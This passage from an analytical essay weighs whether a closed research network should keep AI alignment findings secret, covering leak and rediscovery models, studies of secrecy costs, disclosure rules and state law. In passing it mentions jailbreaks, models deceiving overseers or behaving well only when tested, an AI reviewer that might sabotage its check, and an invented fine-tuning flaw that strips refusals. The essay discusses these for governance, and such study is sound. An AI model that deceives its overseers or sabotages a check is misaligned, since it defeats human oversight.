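Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each major model that anyone can download with the first publicly available closed model to match its score. At release, several leading downloadable models were between 2 and 6 months behind. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry, in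 *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in computer security.

These lags are for overall ability, and a developer can match a rival's score without finding the same insight. Some of the catch-up may come from distillation or from reading published papers. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the scores earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer. But if a network withheld a capability insight to keep less careful developers from building a stronger model, it would gain little once they had built one another way, even if the insight were still secret.

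How soon outsiders rediscover an alignment finding probably depends on the kind of finding. Jailbreaks are the easiest to rediscover, since anyone with an account can search for them and AI can automate the search. Explanations of how a certain kind of training makes models deceptive take longer, because researchers have to train models and run experiments as well as think of the idea. They can do much of this on downloadable models, so a company's lead may be short unless the behaviour appears only in its newest system. Nobody will independently write the same questions as a secret test set, although another team might write some that test the same thing.

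### Adding the risks together

A rediscovery rate is easiest to combine with other risks when expressed as the average number of times a year that outsiders would find a given result. A rate of 0.5 means an average wait of two years, and a rate of 2 means six months. The evidence converts roughly to the following rates.

| Evidence | Observed | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | Outsiders took 2 to 6 years | 0.2 to 0.5 |
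| Differential cryptanalysis | Outsiders took 16 years | 0.06 |
| RAND's collection of flaws | 5.7% in a year | 0.06 |
| Flaws in Herr and colleagues' study | 12.7% in an assumed three months | 0.5 |
| Binder's problems, 1975 to 2025 | About 1% a year | 0.01 |
| Binder's problems since May 2026 | 38% to 95% a year | 0.4 to 0.95 |
| Raschka's downloadable models | 2 to 6 months behind at release | 2 to 6 |

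The rows measure different things, and a rate based on a single historical case is little more than a guess. But the range is wide. Outsiders might take 17 years on average to reach a finding like those in RAND's collection, but only a few months to reach one that resembles a general advance in AI.

Suppose a network has N members, each with a yearly risk p of leaking a particular finding. Thieves take it at a rate of h a year, and outsiders rediscover it at a rate of r. If these risks are constant and independent of one another, the chance that the finding is still secret after t years is

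S = e^(−(Np + h + r) × t)

The risks add together, so the largest one mostly determines how long the secret lasts. For illustration, let p be 0.001, about four times Grimes's higher estimate of the leak rate, and let h be 0.05, or one theft every 20 years on average. Nobody has measured either number for an alignment network.

| Rediscovery rate (r) | Members (N) | Secret after 3 months | After 1 year | After 5 years |
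|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 90% | 67% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 500 | 81% | 43% | 1% |
| 2 | 50 | 59% | 12% | Under 0.01% |
| 2 | 500 | 53% | 8% | Under 0.01% |

If outsiders are slow to rediscover the finding, keeping the network small makes a large difference. A network of 50 has a 67% chance of keeping the finding secret for a year, compared with 43% for a network of 500. If outsiders rediscover it quickly, the difference shrinks to four percentage points. The smaller network is still about 1.6 times as likely to succeed, but that helps little when the chance is only 8%.

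At the slower rate, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 10 months with 500 members and 21 months with 50. At the faster rate, this takes a little over three months with 500 members and four months with 50, a difference of three weeks. That is a small gain for excluding 450 people who might have checked the work or built on it.

Some of the new members might otherwise have rediscovered the finding from outside. Adding 450 members raises the leak rate by 0.45, so the larger network is just as secure if their joining lowers the rediscovery rate by the same amount. If the rediscovery rate starts at 2, recruiting the groups responsible for about a quarter of it would be enough. If it starts at 0.3, even recruiting every possible rediscoverer would not make up for the extra leaks. A network could use this argument to admit a careful rival laboratory, but not a reckless one, which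 may be the kind of developer it is trying to keep the finding from.

### Are the risks constant and independent?

RAND's data on zero-day flaws allow a rough test of whether the risk stays constant over time. With a constant risk and an average life of 6.9 years, a quarter of the flaws would end within 2.0 years and a quarter would last more than 9.6. SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017) gives the actual figures as 1.51 and 9.5 years. A few more flaws ended early than a constant risk predicts, but the match is close for such a simple model. The test covers every way a flaw's life could end, so rediscovery alone might follow a different pattern.

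A constant rate is harder to believe for AI research in 2026, because each new model may bring more findings within outsiders' reach. If the rediscovery rate started at 0.3 and doubled every six months, the network of 50 would have a 47% chance of keeping its finding secret for the first year, compared with 67% with a constant rate. A secret that lasted the first year would have only about a 7% chance of lasting the second. The doubling is invented, but Binder's rates rose about fiftyfold in far less time than a long-lived secret would have to last.

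Findings also differ in how quickly outsiders rediscover them, so using an average rate for all of them can be badly misleading. If outsiders rediscovered half of a 50-member network's findings at a rate of 0.06 and the other half at a rate of 2, about 22% of the findings would stay secret for five years, nearly all of them from the slow half. The average rate of 1.03 would suggest that almost none would. A network would therefore do better to estimate the rate for each finding and put most of its effort into those that outsiders are unlikely to reach soon.

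The risks are not independent either. Even a partial leak can speed up rediscovery, which the formula does not account for. Outsiders can also influence one another. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. That may have been chance, but people often look for the same things at the same time because they have read the same papers or started using the same tools. A new model that makes one of the network's secrets easy to find may expose several others in the same week.

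Members might not notice when outsiders rediscover a finding. GCHQ could read about Diffie and Hellman's discovery in a journal because academics wanted credit for it. But a company that rediscovered a way to train models faster would probably keep quiet, as would a government that found a new way to attack models. The network could then spend years protecting a finding that outsiders already had.

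## What does secrecy cost in research output?

While a closed network keeps a finding secret, researchers outside have to work without it, and members have fewer colleagues who can help them. Economists have measured these kinds of losses in four settings where a war, a law or a contract restricted some researchers' access to knowledge but not others'. None of the settings was a closed network like those proposed for alignment, so their relevance depends on who lost access, and to what.

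### Secret patents in the Second World War

The American patent programme of the Second World War came closest to full secrecy. From July 1940, the Patent Office could order applicants to keep their inventions secret, under a forerunner of the law it later used against George Davida. It issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, on inventions including radar, codes and synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

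Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this mass release to measure how secrecy affected later inventions. Patents cite closely related earlier inventions, so the number of citations a patent receives gives a rough count of follow-up work. Officials had chosen important inventions for secrecy, and these later received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year, so a simple comparison would have made secrecy look beneficial. Gross instead compared secret patents by filing date, because an invention filed in 1940 could spend five years under an order and one filed in 1945 only a few months. He measured each year's secret patents against others of the same type and year, including some that officials had reviewed but left open.

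Among firms outside the government's war research programme, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely than those from 1940 to receive at least one citation. There was no such difference among patents that officials had reviewed but not restricted. Inventions that stayed secret for longer received fewer citations from patents filed three or four years after them, but the gap then faded. Some follow-up work seems never to have happened, but inventors did not permanently forget the original ideas.

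Gross found no detectable effect for contractors in the war research programme, and when he combined them with the other firms, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to trusted people who needed it, such as military suppliers. This made them a little like full members of a closed network, while the other firms were more like people who could submit material to porby's proposed network but not read anyone else's. The contractor result is the most encouraging one in the four studies for anyone who wants to build such a network, but contractors also had the government as a customer, which may explain it just as well.

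Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. Gross's estimates imply that a non-contractor whose wartime applications in a field all became secret was about 40 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the five years after the war than a firm with hardly any secret applications. About 25 points of that difference remained in the late 1950s. Gross thinks firms more likely cut back their research than kept inventing without applying for patents, because small firms reacted most and large firms are usually the ones that switch to trade secrets.

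The orders do seem to have kept the inventions out of print. Gross took 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents and traced them through the text of other patents and Google's collection of scanned books. Use of the words from secret patents did not rise unusually before 1945, then jumped when the orders ended. This method can detect publication but not spying, and other wartime security measures also helped. Even so, the result suggests that most of these inventors kept quiet for as long as five years. They did so during a war and under threat of prison, and a private network could not threaten its members with prison.

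### Scientists cut off after 1914

The First World War separated scientists in Britain, France and later the United States from those in Germany and Austria-Hungary. Journals arrived late and international conferences stopped. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They found that the share of citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85%, relative to research from the scientists' own countries. Citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall, so scientists probably didn't cite the new work because they hadn't heard of it.

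Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists in fields that had relied on leading enemy research with those in fields that had relied on leading research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on German work, while American biologists had not. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists' output in top journals fell by 33% relative to the biologists' and had not recovered by 1930.

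For that estimate, Iaria and colleagues defined leading research as the most-cited 1% of papers. When they widened the definition to the top 3%, the effect was less than half as large. The loss also fell mainly on the most productive scientists, whose output fell by at least five times as many papers as that of the less productive half.

War disrupts research in many other ways, but the result held when the team allowed for casualties, left out chemists (many of whom worked on weapons) and compared scientists in the same field and alliance. Other effects of the war may still explain part of the result, but the pattern fits a loss of knowledge better than general disruption.

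A closed network would cut off far less research than the First World War did. It would withhold a small part of one field's results, and its members could still read everything published outside. Outsiders would therefore bear most of the loss, unless other groups responded by keeping their own work private. But if the network withheld the most important findings, outsiders would lose the kind of research whose absence did the most damage after 1914.

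### Restricted genes and mice

Much milder restrictions have also reduced research. Around 2000, the company Celera was racing the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. Celera's 2001 draft included 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use the data for non-commercial work but could not redistribute them. Companies paid for access and had to negotiate a licence for any resulting product. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

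Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared Celera's genes with others sequenced in the same year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for the others. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. Part of the gap existed from the start, because the public project had prioritized genes with known medical value. Williams therefore also compared the same genes before and after their release, and genes released in 2002 with those released in 2003. She concluded that Celera's terms had reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%. For the genes released in 2003, knowledge of their links to traits and diseases still lagged several years later.

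This effect came from fees, licences and legal uncertainty, because Celera did not keep its genes secret. A network that made members sign restrictive contracts before reading anything might lose some of their work in the same way. Williams does not conclude that Celera harmed genetics overall, since competition from the company may have led the public project to finish sooner.

DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering laboratory mice. Academics who wanted to use these methods needed costly licences and had to report to the company every year. In the late 1990s, DuPont relaxed these restrictions through agreements with the US National Institutes of Health. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, researchers then needed only to fill out a one-page form and pay a small fee.

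*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared citations to the papers that introduced 130 of these mice with citations to about 2,000 papers on mice that the agreements did not affect. Wider access raised annual citations by 30%. Citations by senior authors who had not cited the mouse before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among those who had was too small to distinguish from chance. The new work also covered more topics. DuPont's terms had evidently kept out newcomers more than established users.

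In the published version of their paper, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) found that wider access to engineered mice did not reduce the creation of new ones, even though having less control over the mice might have led people to stop making them.

Researchers still had to fill out a form after the agreements, so research can increase a lot even with some control over access. A network that approved any competent applicant within a day might lose little research, but one that required a sponsor, weeks of vetting and an employer's consent would probably lose people who only wanted to try out an idea.

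The gene and mouse figures may overstate the loss to science as a whole, because a biologist who disliked Celera's terms could study a different gene. But they probably understate how much full secrecy reduces work on a particular finding, because outsiders can't build on a secret result until they rediscover it.

### What Los Alamos and NSA had

Closed institutions have nevertheless produced some excellent science. The laboratory at Los Alamos opened in 1943 to design the atomic bomb and tested one successfully on 16 July 1945. Along the way, its physicists found and corrected a serious mistake without any outside reviewers. Their main design for a plutonium bomb, which fired one piece of the metal into another, would not work with plutonium from reactors, so in 1944 they reorganised the laboratory around a harder method that used explosives to compress the plutonium.

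Los Alamos was more open internally than the army wanted. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium where scientists from different groups discussed one another's problems. The laboratory did not stay closed, though, because one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

NSA has done good research in secret for much longer. It knew about differential cryptanalysis 16 years before academics published the method, and at least one of its secretly developed designs has stood up well to outside attack. It declassified the Skipjack cipher in 1998, and within a year academics had found an attack on a version with 31 rounds, but they could not break the full cipher, which had 32.

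Los Alamos and the NSA both had a great deal of money and enough experts for staff to check one another's work. The Manhattan Project, which included Los Alamos, cost about $2 billion at the time, and the NSA has long been known as one of the largest employers of mathematicians in the United States. The biggest AI companies could match this concentration of money and talent in their own field, but a network of a few dozen independent researchers could not.

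Los Alamos and NSA could also tell when they had succeeded, because a working bomb explodes and a codebreaker with the right key can read the message. Staff could not go on believing a wrong answer for long, even if they all shared the same assumptions. MIRI's secret research had no comparable test, and Nate Soares could not tell why its most promising project had failed.

### Does alignment have a test of success?

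Some alignment research has a clear test. Anyone with access to a model can check whether a jailbreak works on it. If a researcher claims that a new method speeds up training, a colleague can train a model with it and measure the result. Researchers can also plant a hidden flaw in a model and see whether another team finds it, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

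A claim that a model is safe is much harder to test. As Navaie points out, researchers have to show that unacceptable failures will not occur, and no finite set of tests can cover everything a capable model might encounter. Even if a model scores 99.9%, its failures in the other 0.1% of cases may matter more. A model might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, which would make the result misleading.

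Cryptographers have a similar problem, because no amount of testing can prove that a practical cipher is secure. They publish designs, invite others to attack them, and become more confident as the attacks fail. The NSA could partly replace those outsiders with its own staff, but even they missed things.

In the early 1990s the US government promoted Clipper, a chip that encrypted telephone calls with the Skipjack cipher but let the authorities listen in with legal permission. Each chip sent a block of data that officials could use to recover the key, and the receiving chip checked that the block was valid. In 1994 Matt Blaze, an outside researcher from AT&T Bell Laboratories, experimented with a related device and found a basic weakness in the system around the cipher, though the cipher itself was sound. The validity check was only 16 bits long, so a user could try random blocks, about 65,000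 on average, until one passed. Officials would then be unable to recover the key.

A closed alignment network would be in a similar position. Its members could probably judge attacks and capability insights well by trying them out. They would be worse at judging whether a safeguard had remaining weaknesses, because that judgment depends on how many capable people have tried to break it.

### Mistakes, repeated work and careers

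The arithmetic Conjecture used for leaks also applies to noticing mistakes. Suppose each reader has a 2% chance of noticing an error, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reader notices it is 18% with 10 readers (1 − 0.98^10), 64% with 50, and 98% with 200. If the error is subtle and each reader has only a 0.2% chance, 50 readers would catch it about 10% of the time and 500 readers about 63%.

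These probabilities are invented, and a few specialists may catch as many errors as hundreds of casual readers. But the calculation shows why small compartments are a particular problem. If only 10 of a network's 500 members are allowed to read a finding, the network has little protection against mistakes in it. A moderately large group can catch most ordinary errors, but subtle ones may need more readers than the network could safely admit.

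Publishing a result openly does not guarantee that anyone will check it. Navaie found no independent verification in the ten alignment papers he assessed. He judged that only one met his standard for transparency, although nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks. A closed network that paid some members to repeat important experiments might check results better than the open field does now, if those members had access to the models, data and computing power they needed.

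Secrecy also leads people to repeat work without knowing it. The Americans who invented public-key cryptography spent years on problems that GCHQ had already solved. Outsiders may also spend months on an approach that members already know is hopeless. When two teams reach the same answer independently, the repetition can provide some confirmation, but only if someone compares their results.

Newcomers would probably lose the most. They accounted for much of the extra research after DuPont relaxed its terms, and a network can't easily identify them in advance because they have no record in the subject. A graduate student who might find an error in a result, or a new use for it, would first need to know the result existed and then persuade someone to share it.

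Members would also lose out, because secret results do little for a scientist's career. James Ellis died in November 1997, a few weeks before GCHQ acknowledged his work on public-key cryptography. JASON's members avoid most of this problem by keeping ordinary academic careers. A young researcher working full time in a closed network would have less to show a future employer, so the network might struggle to recruit people with good alternatives. None of the four economic studies measured this effect, and generous pay could offset some of it.

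### What restricted evidence can support

Members may eventually want people outside the network to act on their findings, for example by approving a model for release. Those people would have to decide how much weight to give a claim when they can't see the evidence. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide this for papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

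They argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to check. For instance, a company may report that outside testers found its model gave no dangerous amount of help with chemical or biological weapons, but it will almost never publish the test procedure or explain how it decided what amount would be dangerous.

Under the proposal, the strength of a claim would depend on who could examine the evidence. If the public could rerun the test, the claim would be as well supported as one from an ordinary experiment. If only a confidential panel or approved auditors could inspect the evidence, its support would be "strong but qualified". If neither the panel nor the auditors could see the evidence, a paper could mention the claim as background but could not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or ready for release.

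Suppose a network announced that a new training method prevented models from deceiving their overseers, but kept the experiments secret. By this standard, a regulator could give the claim some weight if an independent panel had examined the experiments. Without that review, the announcement would be a reason to investigate the method but not to rely on it. If the network confined the experiments to a small compartment, most members would be in the same position as the regulator.

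A company needs less supporting evidence for a warning than for an assurance. If a network reports a new attack, the company can try it on its own model without knowing how researchers found it. If the network reports that the company's model has no serious weaknesses, the company needs to know what the researchers tried, which models they used and how hard they looked. Vishwarupe and colleagues would accept confidential inspection of these details when publishing them would be dangerous.

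## What rules would a working network need?

Confidential inspection works only if someone decides which details are dangerous and something stops the inspectors from passing them on. Three proposals from 2026 contain rules for both. A closed network could borrow rules from all three if it could enforce them, although none of the proposals is a plan for such a network.

### Three schemes and who would enforce them

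Navaie proposes a "disclosure ladder" with four levels. At L0, researchers publish their code, data and results. At L1, they publish with dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details removed. At L2, they show the sensitive material to vetted outsiders, who try to repeat or break the result. At L3, they announce that they are holding something back, explain why, and release it once the danger has fallen. L3 delays publication, so a network could combine it with L2 by showing a finding to vetted readers now and to everyone later.

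Navaie expects conferences, funders and regulators to enforce the ladder, because a laboratory that adopted it alone would have to do extra checks that its competitors could skip. Conferences would reject important safety papers that didn't comply, and funders would spend 5% to 10% of their safety budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. These measures would put pressure on academics, but much less on a company that needs neither grants nor publications.

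Vishwarupe and colleagues propose public, controlled and restricted tiers for NeurIPS papers. In the controlled tier, a panel of five to seven people would usually examine the evidence and publish a short statement on how well it supported the claim. NeurIPS could ask for revisions, label a claim as restricted or reject the paper, but these sanctions matter only to people who want to publish there.

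A trial would review at most five papers per cycle, each taking 40 to 60 hours of panel time. At that rate, a network with 100 findings a year would need 4,000 to 6,000 hours of expert reading, roughly a year's work for two or three people, but porby could not find even one willing coordinator.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) assumes an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Scher, who works for MIRI, lists 28 measures that could help governments check that nobody is doing banned research. Under some of them, organisations doing permitted but sensitive work would submit their results to inspectors before publication, and their staff would work in secured rooms without personal devices. States would enforce the agreement, possibly with prison sentences. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of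 its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

| | Navaie | Vishwarupe and colleagues | Scher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Alignment research | Safety claims at one conference | Research under an international agreement |
| Who decides | A committee for each restriction | Paper reviewers and a confidential panel | Inspectors |
| Who enforces | Conferences, funders and regulators | The conference | States |
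| Strongest sanction | Loss of publication, funding or sales | Rejection and referral for misconduct | Possibly prison |

Even states would struggle to police small experiments. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the computing power of fewer than eight high-end AI chips to develop. A private network could expel members or sue them for breach of contract, but it would have far less power than a state, so it would need rules that most members were willing to follow anyway.

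### What to restrict, and who decides

The quickest rule would let whoever made a finding decide whether to restrict it. But researchers can misjudge their own work, and companies often have commercial reasons for secrecy. A published list of restricted topics would be more predictable, though it would also show outsiders where to look.

Navaie prefers a committee for each case, made up of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert. They would complete a form with five parts:

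- who could misuse the material, and how
- how likely and how serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or limited access would reduce it
- which level of the ladder applies
- when, or under what condition, to reconsider

If any part is missing, that is a reason to refuse the restriction. The form therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants secrecy, which suits a field where people disagree so much about what is dangerous.

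The committee's membership is a weaker part of the plan. The researcher has a vote, and when the relevant knowledge is proprietary, a company can replace the outside expert with its own safety team, although more consequential claims still require a named external reviewer. A better network could let the researcher and any affected company give evidence but not vote. It could also refuse to restrict anything merely because it was commercially valuable, and leave companies to protect product plans with their own contracts.

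Deciding what to restrict before the research begins would avoid the problem the NSA had with papers that colleagues had already seen. Scher considers requiring researchers to register sensitive plans in advance, but acknowledges that it is hard to predict where research will lead. A promise to tell the network about surprising results before discussing them with others would burden researchers less.

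### Levels and members

Three levels of access are probably enough if each gives its readers something they can act on: a warning to retest their models, a description that lets them find and fix the problem, or the full method and data. A single level would be easy to run, but every member would see the most dangerous details. Many levels would cause confusion and mistakes.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends redacting sensitive information that isn't central to a result and giving the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security. It also notes that full records help evaluators identify incorrect methods. People who see only a summary should therefore not count as having checked the finding.

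Admitting whole organisations would be simpler and faster than admitting individuals, but it would let in employees whom nobody had vetted. Foreign members may need export licences for some findings. The network should ask every applicant whether the law obliges them to pass on what they learn, since Microsoft had to change the warnings it gave companies with such a duty.

Independent researchers have no employer to vouch for them or secure their computers. Two existing members could vouch for them instead, and the network could lend them a locked-down laptop or provide remote access. Relying on members' referrals would favour people who already had contacts, so the network would also need another way to join, such as a paid trial project. Excluding independents would be safer in the short term, but they are the people most likely to publish the same finding without knowing that anyone wanted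 it kept quiet.

The easiest way to admit competing companies is to decide access separately for each finding. A company whose model has a flaw needs the details, while a competitor whose model doesn't have it may need only the warning. The NeurIPS proposal has stricter conflict rules for the people who judge restrictions. Its academic panellists could not have received money from a frontier AI company in the previous two years, and nobody could judge a paper by someone they had co-authored with in the previous five years. Because the field is small, these rules would exclude many of the best-qualified people. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let industry researchers advise the panel without voting, which seems a sensible compromise.

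### Compartments, secure rooms and marked copies

The network could organise compartments by subject or by finding. A subject compartment, such as "deception", would let specialists notice connections but would expose many secrets if one person leaked. A compartment for each finding would limit that damage but make it easier for two groups to duplicate work. A small compartment of either kind would be poor at catching mistakes, so each should include a few capable readers from outside the project, with time and money to repeat the main experiment.

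Readers could receive copies or visit a secure site. The NeurIPS plan prohibits local copies. Panellists would read on the secure system of a host that the conference chose for its expertise, and the system would log their access. Scher's secured rooms would also keep out phones and other personal devices. Both arrangements would prevent careless forwarding, but readers could still remember an idea. They would also slow research unless the site had enough computing power for members to run experiments there. A network could reserve secure reading for full methods and data, and send out copies of the warnings.

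The network could trace some leaks by giving each reader a slightly different copy. Choosing between two equivalent phrases in nine places would give 2^9 = 512 versions, enough for 500 readers. This would help if somebody posted a page word for word. But two readers could compare copies and find the differences, and an AI system could reword the text in seconds. A leaked copy might also point to an innocent person whose account a thief had used, so the network should treat a match as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

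### AI readers

Most researchers now work with AI systems, so a complete ban on letting these systems read restricted findings would be burdensome and hard to enforce. But an ordinary assistant could leak what it read. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the lack of safe ways to exchange insights from sensitive data as already limiting how far AI research agents can collaborate.

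A workable compromise would be to run approved models on the secure site, without internet access or any memory that lasts after the session. Scher describes an AI reviewer that would inspect a company's code and report only possible violations to human inspectors. A similar system could take over some of the coordinator's work by telling a member that a new submission duplicates a secret project, without giving further details. Scher warns that users might trick such a reviewer, or that it might sabotage the check, so people would still have to test it with known examples.

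Training a model on a finding should have a stricter rule than reading it, because the model could later reproduce the finding for anyone who uses it. The network should ban such training by default, with an exception for projects that need it, for example to build a detector for the flaw the finding describes. The resulting model would have the same restrictions as the finding.

### Expiry, appeals and penalties

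Restrictions could end on a fixed date, after an event such as a repair, or only when members agreed to lift them. A fixed date might arrive before the repair, and an event might never happen. The third kind would be the most likely to outlast its purpose, since nobody would have to justify it again. The safest default would be to release findings automatically on a set date, unless a new panel extended the restriction and gave reasons. This rule would work badly for capability insights, because their danger has no natural end.

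Navaie would have a new committee review any contested restriction, with at least half its members new to the case. Someone could object that the restriction was too broad, that the first committee was not independent, or that the review date had passed. Outsiders can object only if they know a restriction exists, so Navaie wants a public log listing the kind of material, the level of restriction, the review date and the committee members who approved it. The NeurIPS panel would sign its statements by role instead of by name. Names would make reviewers more accountable but might show spies whom to approach. A network could name its standing panel without revealing who had handled which case.

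Penalties should be lighter for mistakes than for deliberate disclosure. If a member loses their job for emailing the wrong file, the next person to do so will probably keep quiet, and the network will lose hours it could have used to limit the damage. The network might therefore require only retraining for members who promptly report their mistakes, but expel and sue those who sell a finding. Large companies would be the hardest members to punish because the network would struggle without them. Instead of expelling a company, the network could suspend its access to new findings while still sending it safety warnings.

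### What the law would not let developers keep inside

California and New York have passed laws that require developers to disclose certain facts, even if they have promised a network to keep them secret. Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer has no such duties for a model below that threshold, however capable it is. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is already in force. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

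Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. One kind of reportable incident, close to alignment research, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce the behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

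Under the exception for tests, a network may keep the result private if researchers provoke deception in an experiment. But the developer has to report it if the same model deceives them during ordinary work and the deception meets the law's other conditions. New York allows only 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe so, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

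Both states exempt these reports from public disclosure. Officials can pass them to other parts of government, though, so a finding that led to an incident report would reach people the network had not chosen. Both laws also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state regular confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

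When these large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reasons for redaction allow.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that learned through the network of a serious flaw in its safety training could probably keep the details private, but it would risk breaking the law if it kept telling the public that the training was reliable.

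A developer also may not sign a contract that stops certain employees from warning the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This rule protects staff who assess or manage critical safety incidents, so it would cover many of the people a company would likely send to the network. It would not cover an independent researcher, and Morrison Foerster notes that New York's law has no whistleblower protections. The network's agreement should therefore allow every member to report such dangers to the authorities.

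Congress may change all of this by overriding state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override them. The network would have to keep reviewing its disclosure rules.

### One flaw from submission to release

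An invented case shows how these rules might work together. An independent researcher in Lisbon finds that training on about 200 harmless-looking examples makes several companies' models stop refusing dangerous requests. The companies sell a service for training these models on customers' own examples, so an attacker could use the flaw without stealing anything.

She submits the finding on Monday 1 March 2027, before showing it to colleagues. Two staff members read it that day. On Wednesday a panel of three, none of them connected to the companies, approves a restriction until 1 June. A lawyer checks whether any of the intended readers needs an export licence.

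On Thursday 4 March the network publishes a log entry with the finding's subject (safety training), the release date and the names of the standing panel. The network leaves out any mention of customer training, because that clue might be enough for somebody with a good AI model to find the flaw. Members get access the next day.

| Level | What readers see | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The examples, code and results | 30 |
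| Working | A description of the flaw and a remote test for it | 60 |
| Warning | Advice to retest models that customers have trained | 410 |

The 30 full readers are the researcher, the two staff, the panel, four engineers from each of five companies, and four people who will repeat the experiment. On 15 March, the people repeating the experiment confirm the flaw in four companies' models and find that a mistake in the original test produced the fifth company's result. The fifth company's engineers then lose access to the examples.

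By 26 March the four companies are screening customers' examples, and by 30 April they have changed their safety training. The testers then try to defeat the repairs. One repair fails, and the company responsible corrects it by 21 May. On 1 June the researcher publishes her explanation, the test and the results under her own name. The panel holds back the 200 examples until 1 September, because one company has also released a model for download and cannot repair every copy. Extending that date would require a new panel.

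The secret might well not last until June. If outsiders rediscover such a flaw twice a year on average, the earlier survival formula gives it about a 59% chance of lasting that long. Suppose that on Thursday 18 March, in week three, an anonymous post accurately describes the method but omits the examples. The companies have not finished their screening, so they suspend customer training that afternoon. On Friday all 500 members receive the working description. On Saturday the network publishes a warning, the test and some temporary precautions, because developers outside the network now face the same attackers. It still withholds the examples, which would save an attacker some work. The researcher is free to publish her explanation immediately, so that the anonymous author doesn't get the credit.

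If the post instead said only that something was wrong with safety training, the network would stay silent, because confirming the rumour would draw attention to it, and the companies would hurry their repairs. In either case, a separate inquiry would look for the source. Ninety people knew enough to write the accurate post, but an outsider might have found the flaw independently. The network should not delay its warning for an inquiry that might never identify a source.

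### Power and embarrassing results

Critics could object that a closed network would concentrate power. Its members would learn about dangers and fixes before anyone else, and large companies could use their influence over it to hold back smaller competitors. Scher acknowledges that powers to restrict research could also be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate work.

A network could limit this advantage by sending urgent warnings to affected non-members, banning the commercial use of other members' findings, and denying companies a majority on its panels. Vishwarupe and colleagues would also spread confidential review among several institutions, partly so that no single government or funder could control it. These rules would work reasonably well for flaws, because members gain little from a flaw once everyone has fixed it, but badly for capability insights, which engineers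 could hardly avoid using. A group of leading companies that shared such insights only with one another would also look a lot like a cartel. The objection is a strong reason to keep capability insights out of the network's exchange, even though they are among the findings that some people most want to restrict.

Members might also use the network to hide embarrassing results. The public log and a rule barring companies from voting on findings about their own models would help prevent this. Navaie also proposes random checks and a lottery that selects some important claims for independent testing, so that a laboratory could not steer reviewers towards its best work. Similarly, an outside reviewer could read a random tenth of the network's restrictions each year and report how many seemed unjustified.

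These checks could only cover what members submitted. A company could still hide a result by not submitting it. Scher's proposal that organisations keep records for inspectors would address this, but companies would be unlikely to accept it unless the law required it. The network could at least leave authors free to publish anything the panel declined to restrict, so that submitting a finding never gave a company a new excuse for keeping it secret.

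### One member who thinks publication is right

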